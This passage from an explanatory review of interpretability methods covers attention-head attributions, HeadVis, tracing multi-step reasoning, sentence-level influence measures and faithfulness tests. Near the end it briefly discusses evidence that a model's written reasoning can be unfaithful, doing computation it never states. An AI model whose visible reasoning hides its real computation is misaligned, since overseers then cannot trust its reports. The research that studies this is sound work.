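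*correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more general objection. If the options come before the question, the causal mask stops the option tokens from attending to the question, so they cannot carry a reliable "correct answer" feature. Yet in three pairings of a Llama 3 model with a question type, accuracy was above 90% in either order, and nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer.

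This shows that "correct answer" features can't be the only mechanism. Llama may still use them when the question comes first, since the same heads could match different features in the two orders, as the post acknowledges. Comparing QK attributions for both orders would be a good way to find out.

#### The colour of a banana

Haiku answers "Yes" when a prompt asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the prompt has "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that Haiku first works out the colour and then compares it with the one in the prompt, as they had expected. Both answers depended on attention from the colour word back to "banana", but different heads carried the information in each case.

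Some heads, called concordance heads, attend to "banana" when the colour fits, while others, called discordance heads, attend to it when the colour doesn't fit. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, and pairing "red" with "banana" does the opposite. In a map averaged over heads, the line from "banana" to the colour could therefore look the same in both prompts, although it indicates a fitting colour in one and a wrong colour in the other.

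To test this, Kamath and colleagues kept "yellow" in the prompt but strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either type could also reverse an answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering than the reverse, perhaps because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of the claim.

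The same heads seem to check sums. Haiku accepts 18 + 5 = 23 and rejects 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 interacts with "5" or "6", and the effect on the two groups of heads reverses between the prompts. Again, there was no clear sign that Haiku calculated the sum first. This finding is based on attention patterns and attributions, so it is less certain than the result for bananas.

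### HeadVis and the general role of a head

These explanations each began with a prompt. A head's behaviour on one prompt may be a small part of what it does, and a name such as "concordance head" could be wrong for most texts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present an interactive tool for examining one head across a large collection of texts. They used it on Haiku in roughly this order:

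1. They plotted all heads by measures such as the induction score, which is the average attention a head pays to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and picked a head with an extreme value.
2. They looked at texts in which the head attended strongly and texts in which it attended weakly, and guessed what it was doing.
3. They calculated QK attributions for puzzling edges, along with OV attributions, which split what the head moves into pairs of features in the same way.
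4. They wrote new sentences to test the guess.

QK attribution worked well on a head that matches rhymes. In a poem, the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The attribution traced this to a match between a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as in an ordinary induction head. A map of tokens would show a link from a line break to "gleam", which looks meaningless without the features.

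#### One head with three behaviours

An earlier study had found a head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that the head also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of a year, since the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which supports treating them as distinct.

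Knowing that the head responds to years still didn't make it predictable. The attention patterns and QK attributions both suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, and they don't explain why. An attribution explains a single example, so only a systematic test like this one can show where a rule stops.

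The head that selects multiple-choice answers also has a broader role. None of the texts in which it attended most strongly contained multiple-choice questions. In dialogues, sentiment labels and other texts, it seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. Different features were active each time, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single general behaviour, though they examined only a few examples and can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

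This also bears on the LessWrong objection. If Llama has similar heads, they could select answers in both orders by matching different signs of relevance, though nobody has tested this.

#### The odd one out

A fourth head often attends between places and people. Luger and colleagues noticed that it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" but not to "Modrić", although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. They suspected that the head tends not to attend between things that belong together, so they wrote 185 sentences listing five cities as being in one country, though one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

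The query and key vectors explain where the head attended. After subtracting the average across countries and cities, a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, where −1 means exactly opposite. The average for foreign cities was 0.01. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities were somewhat similar (0.17), so the head's matrices reverse the relationship.

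This is convincing for sentences of that form. In ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear, and some examples didn't involve places. The sentences also test only where the head attends, not whether this affects what Haiku writes.

One ordinary text, a passage about a trip to Zambia, looked like a counterexample. The head put a weight of 0.87 on an edge from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The top QK attribution matched an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and that head's OV circuit wrote the Zambian features that the later head read.

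When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10. This fits the idea that the head attends less to matching pairs. But the median for 51 other African countries was only 0.27, so most of the fall occurred even when the country didn't match. The Zambian feature explains part of the edge, and something specific to "Ivory Coast" in this passage seems to explain much of the rest.

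The example still shows that token labels can mislead. Someone with only an attention map would probably dismiss a thick line from "a" as an attention sink or a mistake. To check the suggested cause, one could block the earlier head's edge from "chikumbuso" to "a" and see whether the later head attends less to "a".

### What QK attributions can miss

Because tokens compete in the softmax, a head can follow a rule that no single edge shows. If a head gives names a score of 8 and other nouns a score of 4, it will attend to a name when there is one and otherwise to another noun. The attribution for an edge to that other noun would look the same whether or not a name was present. Luger and colleagues have examined only one edge at a time and don't know how often heads use such rules.

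Reconstruction error also limits the method. In the study of harmful requests, error terms interacted with the refusal feature in ways that the researchers couldn't characterise. Anyone who reports a QK attribution should therefore state how much of the score the labelled features cover. If the features account for 2 of the 3.6 difference in score between "1945" and "1776", nearly half of the difference is unexplained, even if the labels look sensible.

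The computation may also be spread over several heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained dictionaries of 100,000 attention features on an 18-layer model. Normally, each feature could use any mixture of the heads in its layer. When they restricted each feature to one head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They also found that one dictionary covering two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries.

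Jermyn and colleagues take the dictionary result as evidence that models spread single behaviours over heads and layers. Luger and colleagues suspect the same, but they have no confirmed example from a real language model of a behaviour that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. The dictionary result could also have a simpler cause, since a group of heads that each do a similar, understandable job would be hard to describe one head at a time. In either case, explaining one head may explain only a fraction of an edge, and the head loadings estimate the size of that fraction.

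Even a head with a single purpose may be hard to describe, because its queries and keys have many entries and it can compare many independent properties at once. Luger and colleagues hope that most behaviours need only two to six dimensions, which people can still interpret, but some may need nearly all the dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues couldn't accurately rebuild attention patterns from a reasonable number of one-dimensional matches. About 1,000 features for induction contributed nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features they added.

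Researchers would like to split an attention layer into simpler units that each have one behaviour and together reproduce the layer. Several methods already learn such units, but each unit writes to only one direction, so a head that can copy any word becomes many separate units, although copying is arguably one behaviour. Luger and colleagues suggest trying these methods on heads that people already understand. Their head with three behaviours would be a good test, because a successful split should give three units that together produce the head's original output.

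A different approach is to change the model. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further until they used only about 0.4% of their attention edges. The models predicted text as well as before, and the circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. Explaining where such a model attends should be much easier, but the explanation may not hold for the original model.

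### Attention tools on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools, made several of these methods available in 2026. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced attribution graphs with attention for Qwen3-1.7B, based on work by the research group OpenMOSS. Triangular nodes in the graphs represent attention units, and selecting one shows the pairs of features that most affected where it attended. These units belong to a trained replacement for the attention layers that has its own query-key circuits, so an explanation of where a unit attends is only a hypothesis about the model's own heads.

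HeadVis followed in June, with pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models and a search function that ranks heads by measures such as the induction score (Lin and Chanin, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026). In July, Lin and Chanin let users enter their own text (*Welcome to the J-Space*, 2026). This makes the site useful for the fourth step of the workflow, since users can test a guess about a head on new sentences without running the model themselves.

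For a model that isn't on the site, users can turn to *headvis*, the code that Anthropic released. It contains a working interface, but users have to write most of the code that connects it to their model, and Anthropic doesn't maintain it. Feature attributions also require a sparse dictionary for that model. When the interface colours tokens by their strongest attention, it leaves out the first position. This keeps the usual attention sink from dominating the display but also hides any real use of that token. Luger and colleagues found the link to "chikumbuso" by ranking all heads by their attention between two chosen positions, but the release doesn't include the function that does this.

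The July update also corrected the site's layer numbering for Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, which use full attention in only one layer out of four. In June, Lin and Chanin had counted 192 heads in the smallest Qwen 3.5 model (24 layers of 8 heads), but only 6 of those layers have full attention, which leaves 48 heads. Layer numbers noted for these models before the correction may now refer to different heads, so they are worth checking again.

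## Tracing reasoning over several steps

Many answers take more than one step. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", a model would normally have to work out that John Lennon performed the song. It may do this within one forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces the next token, in which case "John Lennon" never appears in the text. It may instead write that Lennon performed "Imagine" before it answers. A map of token-to-token influence can only attach lines to steps that are written out, so the two cases need different methods.

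### Silent steps that match parts of the prompt

Reasoning steps that a model doesn't write out are easiest to trace when each one corresponds to something in the prompt. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for such steps in attention weights. They trained GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, with a separate copy for each k from 1 to 8. A sensible procedure is to find the k smallest numbers and then take the largest of those. They draw this as a tree, with the k numbers as leaves and the answer as the root.

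They recorded the attention weights from the last position to each number in every layer, averaged over heads. A simple classifier then used these weights to guess which numbers belonged to the tree and which one was the root. Because a classifier might do well by luck or by learning the task itself, they compared its F1 score F with the score it reached on the weights of an untrained model:

probing score = (F − F_untrained) / (1 − F_untrained)

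If F is 0.9 and the untrained model gives 0.6, the probing score is 0.75. The trained copies of GPT-2 scored 77 to 94% for finding the tree's numbers and 88 to 98% for finding the root. The original GPT-2, which can't do the task, never scored above 26%. The lower layers were enough to identify most of the k numbers, but the root only became clear around layer 10 of 12, which fits a two-step procedure.

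Hou and colleagues removed heads to check that the model uses these patterns. Removing the 10% of heads whose attention depended most on a number's size sharply reduced accuracy. Removing 40% of the heads, chosen because their attention depended on position in the list, made little difference. This is good evidence that the size-sensitive heads matter. But removing a head removes everything it does, so the experiment doesn't test the individual edges of the tree or the order of the steps.

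The results were more mixed for LLaMA 7B on questions in ordinary language. On ProofWriter, where the model judges whether a claim follows from a list of facts and rules, the score for finding the useful statements fell from 45% with four statements in the prompt to 9% with 24. On school science questions the score was 97%, yet the model answered only 56% of the questions correctly. Attention can evidently pick out the relevant statements even when the model answers incorrectly.

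On ProofWriter, the score for putting the useful statements in order correlated with accuracy at 0.71 across random samples of questions. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model answers better when it follows the tree. But extra irrelevant statements lower both the score and accuracy, so question difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

### A middle term that never appears

In all of these tasks, the prompt contains every node of the tree. The question about "Imagine" differs because its middle term, John Lennon, has no token in the prompt. A token map might show a line from "Imagine" to "is", the last token. That line would look the same whether the model had first identified Lennon or had learned to associate the song directly with Yoko Ono.

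Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to tell these possibilities apart. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models. To remove shortcuts, they dropped a question if the model still answered correctly with part of it missing, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared two groups of a few hundred questions per model, those where the model answered both the full question and its first half correctly, and those where it gave both facts correctly when asked separately but got the full question wrong.

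They looked for the middle term with Patchscopes, a method that makes the model describe one of its own vectors in words. The experimenter takes the vector at "Imagine" and substitutes it for the final "x" in a prompt that lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and so on). If the model continues with a description of John Lennon, the vector probably represented him. The method found the middle term in at least one layer for 41 to 78% of questions, depending on the model and group.

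That range is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same procedure produces a wrong singer. Biran and colleagues treat such figures as lower bounds, since the decoding can miss information that is there. But they tried every pair of layers and sampled three continuations for each, or about 3,000 attempts per question in a 32-layer model, and counted a single hit as success.

The order in which the terms appear is more informative. The table gives the average layers at which Patchscopes first found the middle term, at the position of "Imagine" or its equivalent, and the answer, at the last position.

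| Model | Layers | Middle term, question answered correctly | Middle term, question failed | Answer, question answered correctly | Failures that back-patching could fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% |
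| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% |

In every model, the middle term came first. Biran and colleagues also looked for information moving between the two positions, mostly in the middle layers, and counted a question if any of three methods gave a positive result. By this criterion, they found it in 71 to 97% of questions. Only one of the three methods, attention knockout over seven layers at a time, is an intervention, so the combined figure doesn't show how often the answer depended on that connection.

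They attribute the failures to the model sometimes finding the middle term too late. If John Lennon appears only in the later layers, the layers that could have looked up his wife have already run. To test this, they took the vector at "Imagine" from a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier one, and let the model continue. This back-patching lets the model use the earlier layers again, and it produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the failed questions. Doing the same at the last position fixed 36 to 62%.

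These rates count a failure as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has up to 496 such pairs. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't yet a usable way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair to choose. The table only partly supports their explanation, since the middle term appeared later in failed questions in four of the six models but slightly earlier in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

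### Swapping a spider for an ant

A token map can suggest that information moved from "Imagine" to "is", and a readout of the residual stream can suggest what that information could have been. To test whether the model used the middle term, researchers have to change that term and see whether the answer changes.

Anthropic researchers did this in Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change to the vector there would alter the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions, and average this over 1,000 prompts. The resulting matrix J translates an intermediate vector into the form that the model's output matrix W expects:

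lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the vector to be read, and norm is layer normalisation. The result ranks the words that this vector tends to make the model output, now or later. It also gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer.

One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and in the middle layers the lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions each vector contained and swapped the two amounts. A vector with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would then have 1 and 5, with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6".

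Across 50 two-hop prompts, swapping in a randomly chosen replacement of the same kind made the matching answer the model's top choice in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce these matching answers.

The "spider" direction might already contain some "8", in which case swapping it for "ant" would change the answer directly, without any second step. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. If the "spider" swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth, but swapping the middle term took effect about 17% earlier, at the median. This supports the view that the model has the middle term before it computes the answer.

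Finding a word with the lens still does not show that the model used it. In another experiment, the models read passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in four tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the task was to continue the passage, the swap had almost no effect, and the model kept writing in Spanish.

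The lens also shows reasoning steps that don't move information between tokens. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the last position, 21 reaches the top of the lens's ranking first, followed by 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. An attention map could show attention from the last position to the numbers in the prompt, but it wouldn't show the intermediate results, 21 and 42.

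The spider swap doesn't replace the map either, because Gurnee and colleagues applied it at all positions at once. It shows that the model used the middle term, but not which edge carried it. Making the swap at one position and then blocking edges from that position could identify the edge. The standard lens also covers only single-token words, which excludes many names, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. A failed swap is weak evidence that a concept was unused, since swaps tended to fail when the concept was only faintly present in the lens.

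### Measuring the influence of a written sentence

When a model writes out its steps, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can use earlier results. Developers train reasoning models to write long solutions in this way, which makes a map between tokens unmanageable. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied solutions that averaged about 4,200 tokens, which gives nearly 9 million possible lines between tokens for a single attention head. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, or about 10,000 pairs, so the paper mapped sentences instead.

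They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they kept one correct and one incorrect solution and measured the influence of sentences in three ways.

#### Resampling

To resample a sentence, the experimenter cuts the solution just before it, has the model write 100 new continuations, and compares their final answers with those of 100 continuations that keep the sentence. Bogdan and colleagues discard new continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning, because those don't show what would happen without the original. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two answer distributions, which is zero when they are identical. If 80% of answers are right with the sentence and 40% without it, and all the wrong answers are the same, the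 divergence is 0.38.

Plans and expressions of doubt had the highest scores, and calculations had lower ones. A simpler method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, made calculations look more important because it attributes the result to the sentence that completes a calculation rather than the one that started it. In one problem, the model had to find how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until the 13th sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and it ended with the correct answer, 19. Resampling identified this sentence as the turning point, but forcing an answer did not.

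The same runs can show how one sentence influences a later one, drawn as a line between them. The line's strength is the probability that a sentence similar to the later one appears when the earlier one is present, minus the probability when it isn't. In a problem about page numbers, writing "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made the model 32 percentage points more likely to go back through its steps. The strength can also be negative, as when adding up a total made a later check less likely. Because the model rewrites everything after the cut, the strength includes indirect effects through the sentences in between.

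#### Receiver heads

The second measure uses attention weights. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but some, which they call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks.

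Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads. Removing the 512 of the model's 1,920 heads that concentrated attention most strongly reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37%. With 256 heads removed, the difference between the two groups was too small to be clear. The experiment doesn't test whether the sentences these heads attend to are important, and Bogdan and colleagues note that a sentence's position also affects its score.

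#### Suppressing attention to a sentence

For the third measure, they blocked all later attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and recorded how much the model's token predictions changed in each later sentence. The rest of the solution stayed as the model had written it. If a later sentence had already restated the blocked sentence's result, the model could still use that restatement, so this method comes closer to measuring direct effects. The method is attention knockout on a large scale, and a solution containing a sentence the model can't attend to may be unlike anything in its training data.

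### Do the three measures agree?

The measures agree only a little. The rank correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its average effect on later sentences in resampling was 0.22. For lines between pairs of sentences, the correlation between resampling and suppression was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Resampling and suppression were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, so the agreement is real. But two measures with a rank correlation of 0.20 put two randomly chosen items in the same order only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (assuming roughly normal scores).

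Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Both points are fair. Repeating the resampling and correlating the two runs would show how much agreement is possible given the noise, as comparing the two replacements for each token did in the RIFT experiment. Until then, we can't assume that a line on one of these maps would appear on another.

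The measures agree better on which types of sentence are influential, since all the evidence points to plans and doubts. One exception is sentences that check earlier work, which get a lot of attention from receiver heads but have little influence on the final answer in resampling. A model may often attend to a check that only confirmed what it would have written anyway.

Bogdan and colleagues combine the three measures into a convincing account of how the model solves a problem about binary digits. The model proposes 20, computes 19, flags the conflict, checks its arithmetic, and explains the mistake. Suppression shows strong links between these steps. However, this is only one example, and a reader could give much of the same account from the text alone.

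### CAGE

Resampling needs hundreds of continuations for every sentence. Estimating how earlier text influences each new sentence, then combining the estimates, takes less compute. Many existing methods estimate only the prompt's influence, so they miss how the prompt affects the answer through the steps the model writes in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), which includes this indirect influence. The graph's nodes are pieces of text, unlike those in attribution graphs of a model's internal features.

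CAGE can use any method that scores how much each earlier sentence affected a new one, for example by deleting sentences or using gradients. It applies this method to every generated sentence, sets negative scores to zero, and divides the rest by their sum, so that the scores for each sentence add up to 1. These scores become the weights of edges linking each sentence to earlier ones, and CAGE follows the edges back to the prompt.

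Suppose a prompt says that Tom has three boxes of four pens (P1), he loses two pens (P2), and his sister is called Ann (P3). The model writes "He starts with 12 pens" (G1), "12 − 2 = 10" (G2) and "The answer is 10" (G3). The edge strengths in the table are invented.

| Destination | P1, boxes | P2, lost pens | P3, sister | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| G2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | – |
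| G3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The total influence of the prompt on G1 is just its row, (0.9, 0, 0.1). For G2, the direct influence is (0.1, 0.4, 0), and half of G1's total comes on top, which gives (0.55, 0.4, 0.05). For G3, CAGE adds 0.1 of G1's total and 0.7 of G2's to the direct influence (0, 0.1, 0.1):

(0, 0.1, 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.9, 0, 0.1) + 0.7 × (0.55, 0.4, 0.05) = (0.475, 0.38, 0.145)

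The boxes now have the highest score. A method that counts only direct influence would give them zero and score the sister the same as the lost pens.

The formula Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ gives the scores for the whole graph at once, where A holds the edge strengths and I is the identity matrix. It adds up the products of the edge strengths along all routes, much as rollout does across layers. Walker and Ewetz also give a sum for a single sentence, but the matrix formula is safer to implement. Taken literally, with the original edge strengths throughout, the sum leaves out routes through more than one intermediate sentence, and the scores in the example would add up to only 0.65.

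A prompt sentence's score is also the probability that a random walk ends at that sentence. The walk starts at the answer and repeatedly steps back to an earlier sentence, with probabilities given by the edges, until it reaches the prompt. If all edges into each sentence are equal, every prompt sentence gets the same score, so CAGE does not give early prompt sentences higher scores merely because they are early.

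Making the edges add up to 1 can make weak influences look strong. If a sentence such as "Let me think" depends on two earlier ones with raw scores of only 0.01 and 0.03, CAGE turns these into 0.25 and 0.75. Removing negative scores also hides any sentence that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz tried relaxing both rules and got worse results. They describe the graph as an abstraction "rather than a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation".

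CAGE was tested by deleting prompt sentences in order of their scores and measuring how quickly the probability of the original output fell. The tests used two datasets, MorehopQA, whose questions need several steps, and Facts, where the model has to repeat some of the statements in the prompt. With five scoring methods, two models and two versions of the test, this gave 40 comparisons with direct attribution. CAGE did better in all 40, by 11% on average and by up to 30%. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on arithmetic word problems, by 16% on average.

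The result is consistent, but some wins were tiny. In one, the scores were 0.184 and 0.185, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across examples. On the word problems, Walker and Ewetz also measured how evenly the scores covered the prompt sentences needed for the solution, and CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons. That measure assumes the model relies equally on every sentence a person would need.

These tests check only the scores of prompt sentences, not the edges between generated sentences, which are the new part of the graph and the part that looks most like a record of reasoning. To test the edge from G1 to G2, one could change "12" to "13" in G1 and see whether the model then writes "13 − 2 = 11".

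Others have begun to draw similar graphs informally. A September 2026 demonstration on Qwen3-1.7B used gradients and heavy pruning to connect the tokens of a written answer about the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The resulting graph is only exploratory because no intervention tested it, and its orderly appearance may come from the pruning, which can make almost any graph look orderly.

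### Attention anchors

The web demonstration *Thought Anchors vs Attention Anchors* colours a written solution in two ways, side by side. One side shows scores from resampling, and the other shows "attention anchors", which come from attention weights alone. The formula is

score = Aᴰ · T

where A contains the attention weights between all tokens, averaged over layers and heads, T marks the tokens of the answer, and D is the number of steps. Like rollout, this adds up the products of the weights along all paths, here paths of exactly D steps. A token that affects the answer only through several others can therefore still get a high score.

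To trace back from the answer, the formula needs the transpose of A instead of A. The page defines each entry of A as the attention from a row's token to a column's token, so multiplying in the printed order would score tokens that attend to the answer. Those can only be the answer itself or later tokens.

Early tokens may score highly regardless of the solution's content, because the causal mask favours them here much as it does in rollout. This is an inference from the formula, not a measured result. If every token spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, a path starting at token 1,000 would on average reach token 126 after three steps and token 2 after ten.

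An attention sink makes this worse, because a path that reaches the first token never leaves it. If every other token gives the first token half its attention, then after ten steps 99.9% of the total weight is on the first token. As with rollout, the correlation between the scores and position shows whether this has happened. Several values of D are also worth trying.

Another problem is that averaging over layers lets a path use an edge in layer 40 and then one in layer 2. A vector that arrives in layer 40 can affect layer 2 only in a later forward pass, through text the model generated in between, and the formula doesn't account for whether that happened.

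### Whether the written steps are the real ones

Even a perfect map of influence between sentences would not show that the sentences describe how the model reached its answer. Bogdan and colleagues say this too, citing earlier evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful. For example, resampling can show that writing "Wait, let me check" changes the answer, but not why. The model may then find a mistake, or it may use the extra forward passes for computation it never mentions.

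Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. The copied sentence contained no trace of the calculation, so a map of influence between written words could not have represented it.

In that case, the instructions asked for a hidden calculation. In an ordinary solution, researchers can edit a written result, as with the 12 pens, and see whether the final answer changes to match. If it does, the model used the written number. If the answer stays at 10, the model may have noticed the error and recalculated, or it may have had the answer before it wrote the step. Reading the residual stream just before the step could help distinguish these two explanations by showing whether "10" was already present.

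## Judging whether a visualisation method is faithful

An intervention can confirm one edge on one prompt, but anyone using a method on new prompts needs to know how often its maps are right. Researchers usually test this by removing a method's highest-ranked words from hundreds or thousands of prompts and measuring how much the output changes. These tests have flaws, and papers that use them disagree about which methods are best. People can also misread a faithful map, so a faithful method does not necessarily help its users.

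### Deletion and retention tests

ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of language models, uses two measures. Comprehensiveness is how much removing the top-ranked words lowers the answer's probability. Sufficiency is how much keeping only those words lowers it. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and sufficiency close to zero.

RISE, a 2018 method from image recognition, instead removes the input step by step, which gives a curve of the output's probability. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Map A ranks the words "France", "capital", "of", "is", "The", and map B ranks them "The", "is", "capital", "France", "of". The table shows invented probabilities of "Paris" as words are removed in each order.

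| Words removed | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Each step removes a fifth of the text, so the area under the curve is 0.2 times the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring probabilities. The area is 0.11 for map A and 0.46 for map B. Map A is better because the answer's probability fell sooner. An insertion curve is made by adding words to an empty text in ranked order, so a larger area is better.

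The deletion and insertion curves can disagree. If a passage states the answer twice, the deletion curve may not drop when the first copy is removed, even if the ranking is perfect. The insertion curve would rise as soon as one copy is restored.

Both curves depend only on how the scores rank the words. MAS, a later variant, also penalises scores whose sizes don't match the changes in the output. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, test the sizes differently. They remove random sets of words or sentences, add up the scores of what remains, and correlate these sums with the probability of the original output. If three sentences have scores of 5, 3 and 1, keeping the first and third gives 6 and keeping the second and third gives 4, so the output should be more probable in the first case. This also tests the scores of less important words, which a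 test of the top few ignores.

### What replaces a removed word

When a word is removed, the model needs something in its place, because closing the gap would shift every later word to a new position. A vector of zeros keeps the positions but is unlike anything the model saw in training. The same may be true of a padding token, which normally only fills unused space. A real word of the same kind, as in the RIFT experiment, adds information of its own.

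In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests with zeros and with padding tokens. They removed the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens and summarised the change in the correct next word's log-probability, so a more negative score is better. The table shows their results for German-to-English translation in two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient are established methods, and the two Scopes were introduced in the paper.

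| Ranking method | 4B model, zeros | 4B model, padding | 1B model, zeros | 1B model, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.41 | −0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.34 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.02 |
| Input × Gradient | −1.17 | −0.43 | −1.36 | −1.03 |
| Temperature Scope | −0.99 | −0.48 | −1.29 | −1.04 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.20 | −0.46 | −1.39 | −1.03 |

In the 4B model, Integrated Gradients was the best method with zeros and, apart from random removal, the worst with padding, while Temperature Scope went from worst to best. In the 1B model, replacing random tokens with padding did about 80% as much damage as replacing the tokens the best method chose, so most of that damage came from the padding and the test could barely distinguish the methods. The choice of replacement mattered less in the Llama and Qwen models, where the new methods kept their advantage with both.

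### Controlling how much text remains

Some tests avoid a fixed cut-off by removing words at random according to their scores. Soft-NS, a version of sufficiency, keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets its vector to zero, then measures how close the model's predictions stay to the originals. Soft-NC, a version of comprehensiveness, keeps each word with a probability of 1 minus its score and measures how much the predictions change.

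A method that gives high scores to everything will keep more of the text under Soft-NS and remove more of it under Soft-NC, which can improve both results without ranking the words any better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) demonstrates this on film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while six established methods kept between 8 and 21. Random scores also had a higher Soft-NS, at 0.132, than the six methods, which ranged from 0.032 to 0.089.

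Their correction raises all of a map's scores to the same power, chosen so that the average score equals a target. For example, if four words have scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, the test keeps 1.26 words on average. To keep half of the words, the correction takes the square root of each score (a power of 0.5). The new scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, so the test keeps two words on average. The ranking of the words doesn't change. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and compare the areas under the resulting curves.

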